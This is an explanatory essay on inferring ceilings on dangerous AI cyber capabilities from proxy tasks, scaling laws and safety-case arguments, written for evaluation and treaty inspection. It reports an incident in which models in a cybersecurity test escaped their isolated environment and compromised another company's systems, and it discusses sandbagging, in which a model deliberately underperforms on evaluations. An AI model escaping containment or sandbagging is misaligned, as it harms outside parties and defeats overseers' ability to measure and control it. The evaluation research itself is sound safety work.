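# Inferring ceilings on dangerous AI capabilities from proxy tasks and scaling trends

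## What a capability ceiling is and how one could be inferred

A capability ceiling is a claim that an AI model cannot exceed a stated level on a dangerous task. Developers rely on such claims when they judge a model safe to release, and rival states could in principle write one into a treaty. However, evaluators can seldom run the dangerous task itself. For example, one state might send an inspector to a laboratory in another to report whether a model there could attack an electricity grid. The host may let the inspector try the model on practice hacking puzzles, but nobody will let the inspector test it on a live grid. The inspector has to infer the answer from the model's results on the puzzles, the record of other models and the pace of progress so far.

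In this example, the attack on the grid is the target task, the dangerous task that nobody tests directly. The puzzles are a proxy task, which the inspector can run and treats as a stand-in for the target. A precursor task is an easier task that evaluators expect models to pass before they can do the target task. Only some proxies are precursors.

The usual puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A power grid is a different kind of target because it relies on industrial control systems. Cary and Cebul's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* notes that these systems have a distinct structure, use proprietary communication protocols, and combine ordinary computing with the technology that runs machinery. Evaluators can build more realistic simulations, but only up to a point. *Substantive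 Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified or military systems, and should not do so after recent containment failures. In one such failure, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face.

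The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles but failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI did not conclude that the model was incapable of attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the simulation, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the same model, completed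 Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's simulations had no active defenders, so this success does not establish whether the model could attack a real power grid.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into getting its best performance through prompts, tools, supporting software and further training. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from 2024. In a first evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a type of memory error) in a benchmark. Another team then put different software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about a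 testing configuration.

A model has a capability if a specified actor, with a specified amount of effort, could get it to do the task at a specified success rate. That rate need not be the model's average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes an agent's average performance from the best it can achieve, and treats the best as the pressing question because what works only under favourable conditions today may soon become widespread.

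When a model completes a task, the result sets a lower bound on its capability. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the prompts were poor or that the model refused, ran out of its allotted computation, or deliberately underperformed. AISI stopped its simulated attacks at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and found that performance was still rising at that limit. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes more generally that a developer's own evaluation is a lower bound, which an outsider with better software or more computing power may exceed.

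Probability theory can quantify the asymmetry between success and failure. A test result multiplies the odds that a model is capable by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of that result from a capable model divided by its chance from an incapable one. Kaur (2026) works through both cases in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security vendor's laboratory. If a test gives a false positive one time in a hundred, a reproduced success multiplies the odds by about a hundred. A failure lowers the odds much only if a capable model would probably have succeeded. In one of Kaur's examples, a test draws out the dangerous behaviour 90% of the time from a dangerous model and 10% of the time from a safe one, so a single failure cuts the odds of danger to a ninth. If the test succeeded 90% of the time against both, a failure would leave the odds unchanged.

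Rare behaviour is harder to rule out. Kaur considers using 520 prompts to judge whether a model produces harmful output at a rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. If no prompt produces harmful output, the odds of the higher rate fall only to 77% of their previous value. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result cuts the odds to about 7% of their previous value. So a model's failure to show a behaviour or capability can be informative, provided that the test would have detected it. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can show that tests would detect a model's full abilities, and the argument for limiting training compute instead of capabilities starts from that doubt.

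### Three inferences

An evaluator can use an easier task to infer whether a model could do a harder one. To judge whether a model could attack a power grid, for example, the evaluator picks a task that any model capable of the attack should also manage. If the model still fails after a strong effort to get it to pass, the evaluator concludes that it could not attack the grid. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The key step, which the paper calls substitution, replaces the claim "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities" with the claim "the model fails this set of vulnerability puzzles". The paper also advises developers to start with the least sophisticated attacks that could do serious harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to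 help with harder ones.

An evaluator can also estimate a new model's score on a task it hasn't been tested on by comparing it with models whose abilities are well measured. The evaluator gives the new model a test that all of them have taken, finds its place among them, and bases the estimate on its neighbours' scores on the untested task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) formalizes a version of this problem for benchmarks on which scores no longer separate strong models. Each reference model $r$ has a capability estimate $\theta_r$ and a set of transcripts $\mathcal{T}_r$ of its behaviour on the benchmark. For the new model $m$, the evaluator has only the transcripts $\mathcal{T}_m$ and must estimate its capability, $\hat{\theta}_m$, from them and the reference data. An observational scaling law does something similar with scores, predicting performance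 on a hard task from many models' results on common benchmarks.

The estimate depends on which test is used to rank the models. AISI found that one open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow cyber tasks, but like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. An inspector who had run only the narrow tasks would have judged the model three months more advanced at long attacks than it was.

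For a model that does not exist yet, the evaluator has to extend a trend. The trend may be plotted against time or against the amount of computation used in training, and a curve fitted to training computation is called a compute scaling law. AISI measures progress in cyber skills by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the time horizon after a year would be about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. A treaty ceiling would have to use AISI's fitted curve as a prediction, although AISI cautions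 that it is not one.

### Existing models and future models

Showing that a model cannot attack the power grid takes different evidence from showing that no model the laboratory trains before the evaluators' next visit will be able to. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) separates the procedures that developers follow for each claim. For an existing model, the evaluator lists the ways it could cause harm, designs proxy tasks for them, tries to make the model pass, and acts if it does. For future models, the evaluator has to imagine the harms they could cause, decide which abilities would appear before those harms become possible, design proxy tasks for those abilities, and halt development when a current model passes.

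The claim about future models also assumes that the precursors appear before the dangerous capability, and that the gap between them, in time and in training compute, is wide enough for at least one test to fall inside it. Evaluators can allow for error with a safety margin, by setting a test's alarm threshold below the level of capability they consider dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart see no current method for predicting how large the gap between precursor and dangerous capability is, or whether it exists.

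The Cooling Tower results show how easily a claim about one checkpoint can be mistaken for a claim about another. The April result came from one checkpoint and the May result from a newer one with the same model name. An inspector's certificate would have to identify the exact checkpoint it covers, and would lapse as soon as the laboratory trained the model further.

### Necessary or merely correlated

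What can be inferred about a harder target task from a model's failure at an easier precursor depends on how the two are related. The precursor may be necessary for the target. For example, if no model can attack the grid unless it can find a flaw in a piece of software, it follows logically that a model that cannot find flaws cannot attack the grid. If the two abilities only tend to occur together, failing the precursor makes success at the target less likely, by an amount that someone has to estimate.

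A made-up example gives a sense of that amount. Before the test, the inspector puts the chance that the model could attack the grid at 20%. Of the models that could, 10% would fail the puzzles anyway; of those that could not, 70% would fail. After a failure, the chance that the model is capable is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7} \approx 3.4\%.$$

If 40% of capable models would fail the puzzles, the answer rises to 12.5%. The result depends heavily on the miss rate, which is the share of capable models that stay below the test's alarm level. To measure that rate directly, the inspector would need a set of models already known to be able to attack grids, but the inspector does not know which models can.

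The literature relates proxy tasks to dangerous capabilities by both correlation and necessity, sometimes in the same argument. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but they call a set of proxies adequate only if failure on it implies that the attack is of no concern, which is a stronger condition. Barnett and Thiergart require that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) likewise defines precursory capabilities as those a model needs before it can gain more advanced ones. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of these capabilities.

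It is hard to show that a skill is necessary for an attack, because a single way to attack without it disproves the claim. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators who know the threat well may be able to show this for attacks by people, but see no way to do so for an AI system acting by itself, which might reach the goal by means no human would use. Even when an attack does require a skill, the model may not need it, because people can supply it. The CSIS article describes attackers as already having some of the resources they need, with AI supplying some of the missing ones. For example, a state with its own hacking units may not need the model to find software flaws.

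Even a truly necessary precursor does not make the inference certain. The inference holds only if the model cannot do the precursor task, and the inspector has only seen it fail. Elicitation therefore matters as much here as in other evaluations, but the inspector can test an easier and safer task more often and with more effort.

### Curves and intervals

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It varies so widely between models that researchers plot it on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. For example, the step from $10^{24}$ to $10^{25}$ operations is as long as the step from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$.

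A success rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100%, so a straight line describes it badly. A common choice is the S-shaped logistic curve,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}},$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of training compute (or some other measure of general ability), $x_0$ is the point at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ sets the steepness. With $x$ in powers of ten and $k = 4$, a model with a tenth of the compute at the midpoint succeeds 2% of the time, and a model with ten times that compute succeeds 98% of the time.

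It is hard to infer a ceiling from the flat lower part of the curve. On 50 independent tasks, the model with the 2% success rate would fail every one about four times in ten. It would then have the same score as a model with a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the midpoint, even though ten times more compute would raise the first model's success rate to 50%. Some researchers hold that real abilities can appear even more abruptly. They call an ability emergent if weaker models lack it, stronger ones have it, and extrapolation from the weaker models' scores did not predict it.

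A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next observation with a stated probability, usually 95%. It is wider than the uncertainty about the fitted curve because individual models scatter around the curve. Only the upper end matters for a ceiling, and a 95% interval with equal tails leaves a one in forty chance that the next model lands above that end. That figure holds only if the curve has the right shape and the next model resembles those used to fit it. The 95% bands that AISI publishes show only how far its estimate of each existing model's time horizon might be off, which AISI calculates by repeatedly resampling its tasks and test runs. They do not cover future models.

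### What a treaty adds

A company that infers a ceiling for its own model can revise the inference, because it has full access to the model. It may also be able to act on the revision. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues includes an emergency protocol for taking the system offline if monitoring shows that the safety case is failing. They note that this doesn't work once a developer releases a model openly, because others can copy and redistribute it. A state inspecting a rival's model would have a similar problem, since the rival controls whether the model is shut down. If the test missed a dangerous capability, the inspecting state may find out only when the rival uses it in an attack.

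The rival also has to accept the inference, including the choice of tasks, the alarm level and the amount of elicitation. Goemans and colleagues worry that evaluators inside a company may favour tasks on which the model does poorly, so that deployment can go ahead. A host state would have the same motive, while an inspecting state would have a motive to favour tasks that raise the alarm on its competitor. Both would want to see why failure on the agreed tasks rules out the target capability, and a company's private judgement that the tasks are close enough would do little to convince them.

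A company worried about amateur criminals has to elicit more from its model than amateurs could, but the inspector has to bound what the model could do in the hands of the host state's own specialists. Those specialists may have unpublished attack methods, or a private database of vulnerabilities on which to train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match such specialists, and add that the information needed to judge the specialists' abilities is classified.

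## The case that hard capabilities can be predicted from ordinary benchmarks

An inspector who cannot test a model on a power grid can still give it ordinary tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Some researchers think scores on such tests are enough to predict how the model would do on much harder tasks. In their view, models differ in only a few underlying abilities, and performance on any one task rises smoothly as those abilities grow.

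Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, turned this view into a method. They called it observational because it relies on models that other people have already trained. Fitting a compute scaling law requires training models of several sizes in the same way, which is so expensive that researchers often have only three to five models. With so few points, a curve that rises steeply but smoothly can look like a sudden jump. Public models could fill the gaps, but developers get very different results from the same amount of compute, so a plot of score against compute mixes models that were trained efficiently with models that were not. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with a measure of ability calculated from each model's benchmark scores.

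### A few numbers for each model

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" starts with the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and understanding of several languages. The models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They came from 21 families, or sets of related models in different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2.

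Each model in such a table is a point in a space with eight dimensions, one for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. If models that did well on one benchmark always did correspondingly well on the others, the points would lie along a line, and a single number would describe each model.

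Ruan and colleagues found that one component, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance in models' scores. They interpreted it as general capability. Two more components, one weighted towards mathematics and code and the other towards programming, brought the total to about 97%. In a separate set of instruction-tuned models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, three components explained 98.6%. Ruan and colleagues cite similar results from other data: Ilić found one factor that explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues found three that explained 82% of the variation on another set of tests.

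However, these percentages describe only the variation in scores on the chosen benchmarks. None of the eight benchmarks covers industrial control systems, for example, so two models could differ greatly in their knowledge of those systems without lowering the 97%.

### From compute to a hard task

The method has three equations. In the equation for the benchmarks, $B_{i,m}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $i$, and $S_m$ is the list of the model's components, usually three:

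$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^\top S_m.$$

The weights $\gamma_i$ describe how much benchmark $i$ depends on each component. They come from the analysis of the table, so anyone with a model's benchmark scores can calculate $S_m$.

Training compute $C_m$ determines the components, at a rate that depends on the model's family $f$:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

Here $\theta_f$ is how much ability the family gains each time its compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, and $\nu_f$ sets its starting level. Ruan and colleagues found that, within families, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute ($R^2$ above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The other components followed a linear trend less closely.

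The components in turn determine the success rate $Y_m$ on the hard task:

$$\sigma^{-1}(Y_m) \approx \beta^\top S_m + \alpha, \qquad \sigma^{-1}(Y) = \ln\frac{Y}{1-Y}.$$

The quantity $\sigma^{-1}(Y)$ is the log-odds of success. It is 0 at a 50% success rate, about −4 at 1.8% and about +4 at 98.2%, so a straight line in log-odds becomes the S-shaped logistic curve when plotted as a success rate.

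The values of $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are the same for every family, and much of the case for the method depends on this. It means two models with the same three numbers should do equally well at the hard task, no matter who trained them or how much compute they used.

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. They combined the components into one number for the task, $P_m = \beta^\top S_m + \alpha$. Among Llama 2 models, this number follows a line $w \log C + b$, so the equivalent compute $\bar{C}_m$ of any other model comes from

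$$\log \bar{C}_m = \frac{P_m - b}{w}.$$

For a task in which models unscramble the letters of a word, the fitted line was

$$\sigma^{-1}(Y) = 2.00 \log_{10} \bar{C} - 6.11,$$

with compute in units of $10^{21}$ operations. The Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters used 84 units, which gives a predicted success rate of about 9%. The version with 70 billion parameters used 840 units, which gives about 44%. For three-digit subtraction the slope was 5.50 instead of 2.00, steep enough for a tenfold increase in compute to raise the success rate from 6% to 94%. Someone who had tested one model at each end would see a jump, although the curve between them is smooth.

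### How the predictions did

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weak models and checked them against strong ones. They normally split the models at the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, which left 47 for fitting and 30 for testing. They chose four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Too many of the weak models could already do the arithmetic, so for those two tasks Ruan and colleagues cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed the school mathematics benchmark from the table of benchmark scores.

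The curves predicted the rise on all four tasks, even when fitted to models that performed poorly. Curves that used training compute instead of the components had much larger errors. These results support the view that some apparent jumps come from having too few models on the plot, although researchers still dispute whether that explains all of them.

The method also worked for agents, which are models that act over many steps, for example by using software tools. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on each of two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. From the weaker models, they accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, although these were more than 10 percentage points above the scores used in the fit. The test was small, however, because only a few models were held out. The developers of GPT-4 and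 Claude 2 had not published their training compute, so outsiders could not have fitted a compute scaling law to them. An inspector in a rival's laboratory might also lack compute figures.

A ceiling must also allow for better elicitation, the effect of which may be partly predictable. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for models that answered mathematics problems directly and models that wrote out their reasoning first. The curves from weak models predicted how much the stronger models would gain from writing out their reasoning. The work did not cover fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or heavy computation at the time of answering, and a state that wants the most from its model could use both.

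In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas and promised to test them on future models. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with far more compute than any model in the fit. The formulas predicted the new models' scores reasonably well, and better than formulas based on compute did. Fixing the formula in advance may be the method's most useful feature for a treaty, because two states could agree on it before either knew what the next model would score.

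The misses matter more for a ceiling than for an ordinary forecast, because a ceiling fails whenever a model does better than predicted. When Ruan and colleagues fitted the weakest 80% of models on AgentBench and predicted the rest, they somewhat underestimated the strong models. Their curve for transliterating words into the phonetic alphabet did not match the trend among strong models, possibly because the benchmarks in the table did not cover that skill. Few of the weak models scored above chance on the questions in Persian, and the range of plausible predictions was wide.

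Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks, so their results support inferences about an untested task more strongly than inferences about an untrained model. To predict what a laboratory's next model could do, an inspector would first have to predict its ordinary benchmark scores from its compute and the scores of earlier models in its family. The errors in that step would add to the errors in predicting the harder capability from those scores.

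### Whether the components measure abilities

Psychologists say a personality test has construct validity if it measures the trait it claims to measure. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asked whether the components have this property. He used a much larger table, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning problems.

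Kearns argues that the largest principal component mostly reflects model size. It explained at least 73% of the variance in every version of his analysis, and in a typical one it also followed parameter count more closely than any other component. He also objects that principal component analysis does not account for measurement error. If a model does badly on a task because of an odd answer format, the analysis attributes the low score to the model's ability.

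Model size accounts for only part of what the tasks have in common. When Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation may still reflect compute, because parameter count doesn't include the amount of training data.

He proposed an alternative in which size influences several abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and each task has its own error. To compare it with the method of Ruan and colleagues, he hid one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, fitted the hidden task on the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. His model had a lower average squared error (1.156 against 1.473) and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$). Both had much lower errors than a curve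 based on size alone (3.561).

Errors varied much more between tasks than between methods. With principal components, the squared error was 0.094 for answering questions about a table of penguins and 10.087 for working out when a person could have gone somewhere from a list of their movements. Kearns rescaled the log-odds for each task, so these figures are not directly comparable with errors in ordinary log-odds, but rescaling is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. In his own model, the task about movements depended on an ability that appeared mostly in the largest models and seemed to involve keeping track of events over several steps. An attack on a power grid would probably need a similar ability. If so, typical errors on other tasks could make a prediction about the attack seem more reliable than it is.

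An inspector can use a component for prediction even if it largely reflects model size. But a low value on a component labelled "reasoning" does not show that a model could not carry out an attack that needs reasoning, because a correlation between the component and attack capability does not make the component a necessary precursor.

### One number instead of three

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes further and gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as a combination of 41 benchmarks. Few models have been tested on all of them, and developers stop using a benchmark once most new models score nearly 100%. Epoch links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one, so it can compare models released years apart that share no benchmark.

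The formula comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ now stands for the capability of model $m$ instead of its training compute, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without using compute or release dates. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end reveal little. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives a 90% range for every other model's position relative to these two.

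The slope determines how much an error in the index changes a predicted score. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A model with an index of 140 is expected to score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. If that index were three points too low, the correct predictions would be about 45% and 38%. The inspector would therefore need to know both the slope and the difficulty of the dangerous task, and can't estimate either without scores from other models.

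The technical paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses the same framework to make simple forecasts and look for sudden accelerations in progress. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and members of its safety team helped write it, so a leading developer takes the approach seriously.

A single number is convenient for a treaty, but it doesn't show strengths that are not general. A limit on the general index could permit a model that is unusually good at hacking for its general level. Epoch also publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single scale with four skills, partly because one scale of difficulty cannot represent benchmarks that are trivial for people and hard for models.

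### From a prediction to a ceiling

An ordinary fitted curve passes through the middle of the data, so about half of the models score above it, but a ceiling has to sit above nearly all of them. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that 98% of models stay below at each amount of training compute. They fitted this higher curve by penalising it 49 times as heavily for a model above it as for a model the same distance below. Their data included models that other people had fine-tuned in many ways, so the curve reflects some of what extra elicitation can achieve.

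Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve, intended to lie above 98% of models' scores at a given amount of compute, to models from one period and checked it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of that target. That is a good result for planning a training budget but less reassuring for a ceiling, because a shortfall of 2 points would mean that 4% of models exceeded the limit instead of 2%. On difficult mathematics, the whole curve kept rising over time. The checks covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered, so the results do not show that the curve holds for larger training runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new training recipe or type of model could raise the curve at the same compute.

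An inspector who has a prediction for one particular model can set a ceiling by adding a margin for error. In an invented example, the inspector has fitted a curve to older models' scores on a simulated attack on a power grid. For the new model, the curve gives log-odds of −4, a success rate of 1.8%. Suppose that the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ log-odds units. The success rate that the model has only a 5% chance of exceeding is then

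$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-4 + 1.645s)}}.$$

For a 1% chance, 2.326 replaces 1.645. The results for several sizes of error are:

| Prediction error $s$ (log-odds) | 95% ceiling | 99% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 6% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 66% |
| 3 | 72% | 95% |

The prediction is the same in every row, but the ceiling ranges from low enough to be reassuring to too high to be useful. With an error of 2 units, the inspector could get a 95% ceiling of 9% only if the curve predicted a success rate of about 0.35%. Evaluators would need hundreds of attempts by each model to distinguish a rate that low from zero.

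The inspector would have to estimate $s$ from the curve's errors on models left out of the fit, and published average errors can mislead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that logistic curves missed models' accuracy by an average of 3.56 percentage points over 66 tasks, while a neural network trained to extend the curves missed by 1.99. An error of 3.6 points hardly matters at a success rate of 50%. But if the inspector predicts 1.8% and the true rate is 5.4%, the model succeeds three times as often as expected, an error of about 1.1 log-odds units. Tasks that no simple curve fits can also go unnoticed in an average. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases examined.

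Models from the same family also tend to fall on the same side of the curve, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 unrelated ones would. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for ignoring systematic differences between families. If an inspector ignores them too, the estimate of $s$ may be too small for a model from a family not included in the fit.

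A correct ceiling on the success rate of a single attempt still allows many successes if the attacker can keep trying. At a 9% success rate, fifty independent attempts would almost always include at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the model may fail for the same reason each time and the defenders may respond. A treaty would still have to state how many attempts its ceiling covers.

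### What the method assumes

To fit $\beta$ and $\alpha$, Ruan and colleagues needed scores on the hard task from dozens of weaker models, including some that could occasionally do it. Nobody has such scores for attacks on a real grid, so the inspector can predict the new model's score only on a simulation. The method also helps little if every earlier model has failed the simulation, because a score of zero has no finite log-odds. Epoch replaces zeros with 0.1% when it fits its index, but if all the scores were zero, the height of the curve would depend largely on the replacement value.

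The target task also has to draw on the same components as the benchmarks, and in the proportions found among weaker models. A component that explains little of the variation in ordinary scores can still matter greatly for a particular task. Ruan and colleagues' formula for three-digit subtraction gives the smallest of the three components a weight of 39.55 and general capability a weight of 5.98. The difference is partly because the smallest component varies less between models, but an inspector who kept only general capability would still have lost information needed for the prediction. The same could happen with a dangerous task that depends on a skill the benchmarks barely measure.

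Finally, the new model has to resemble the models used in the fit. Ruan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on text generated by other models, did not follow the usual relation between compute and capability, and benefited from written-out reasoning earlier than other families did. They also did not account for models trained on the benchmark questions. The inspector can partly check for resemblance by testing whether the new model's ordinary scores follow the same pattern as those of older models. That check might miss a model given further training on hacking alone, since this training could leave its ordinary scores unchanged.

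## The case for ceilings built from proxy tasks and a safety margin

An inspector who suspects that a model has had extra training in hacking can test it with proxy tasks such as capture-the-flag challenges. A low score would not prove that the model could never attack a power grid, but some researchers think that proof is too much to ask. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft instead write down why they consider the risk acceptable, show their evidence and leave room for error. A capability ceiling could be justified with the same kind of argument.

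Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and AISI, wrote out such an argument for cyberattacks. They call it an inability argument because it relies on what the model cannot do even without safeguards. Developers already reason this way when they release a model that has failed tests for dangerous capabilities, but they often leave the steps unstated. Goemans and colleagues accept that some of their claims may be false. They want each claim stated explicitly so that people who disagree about the conclusion can find the step they disagree on. Two rival states would also need to be able to find that step.

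### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

The argument is a tree of claims. The developer starts with a broad claim about safety and breaks it into narrower ones until test results can support them. The developer also has to justify each step from a broad claim to narrower ones. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", known reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

The broadest claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues state it in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical limit on risk. The developer then argues separately about cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI, and has to show that these risks are acceptable in combination as well as individually.

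In the part on cyberattacks, the tests cover only known techniques, because nobody can write a test for a technique that does not exist yet. A ceiling based on tests alone would therefore apply only to known kinds of attack. The developer promises to watch for new techniques after release, revise the argument and take the model offline if necessary. Goemans and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this promise: harm may come faster than the monitors can respond, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

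For these attacks, the developer writes a list of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a person with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. An AI model gives "uplift" if it lets an attacker perform like one from a higher tier.

### A data analyst attacks the water supply

Goemans and colleagues work through one risk model in full. The attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, who knows little about security and wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. This attacker has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The next tier up, the cybersecurity apprentice, has the same money and time but also one to three years of professional experience. The developer therefore has to show that the AI model cannot make up for that experience.

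The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In the easiest tasks in the first set, the model gets a short description of a known flaw and has to locate it. Harder ones involve flaws that existing software tools can detect, and the hardest involve complex flaws that nobody has found before.

To interpret the scores, the evaluators need to know how people do on the same tasks, so they ask non-experts and apprentices to attempt them with only internet search to help. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. The developer then claims that a non-expert with the model would score below 40%.

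Volunteers in a study may not be as determined as real attackers, and Goemans and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation. Low effort can bias the result in either direction. If the apprentices don't try hard, they score less than 40%, and the evaluators set the threshold too low and raise false alarms. If the non-experts who use the model don't try hard, the model looks less helpful than it is, and the evaluators may miss a real danger.

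Evaluators can test the model alone, let a person give it hints, or run an experiment in which people use it to complete the tasks. The experiment with people most closely resembles the threat but costs the most. Automated tests are still necessary, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model and get more from it than they would by just asking it questions.

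Finally, the developer has to show that the low score did not come from poor elicitation. How much effort this takes depends on the attacker. Limited effort may be enough if the attacker is a data analyst with $1,000, but for a more capable attacker, evaluators may have to match the best known methods, including fine-tuning, and continue until further work barely improves the score.

Goemans and colleagues also have to rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. They rely mainly on fine-tuning, reasoning that a model could not resist it without a sudden jump in capability, and that smooth scaling trends in the model's family are some evidence against such a jump. So even a ceiling for an existing model depends partly on whether capabilities grow smoothly.

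### What could defeat the argument

The defeaters for this risk model, with the responses that Goemans and colleagues suggest, are:

| Claim | Possible defeater | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| The list of attacks is adequate | Governments keep some attack methods secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| The tasks and thresholds are adequate | Evaluators have incentives to choose tasks the model does badly | Outside review of the tasks |
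| The scores reflect real capability | Skills may combine in ways that the total score does not show | Outside review of the tasks |
| Elicitation matched what attackers can do | Some attackers keep their improvements secret | More conservative thresholds |
| Fine-tuning would reveal hidden ability | States may have better examples to train on | More conservative thresholds |

A conservative threshold provides a safety margin. In the invented example, the evaluators might raise the alarm at 25% instead of 40%. With 40 independent tasks, a model that would succeed 40% of the time has only a 3.5% chance of scoring 25% or less, so the margin protects well against chance. It protects less well against weak elicitation, because a gain as large as the one GPT-4 Turbo made with different software would raise a model's score from far below the alarm threshold to far above the apprentices' score.

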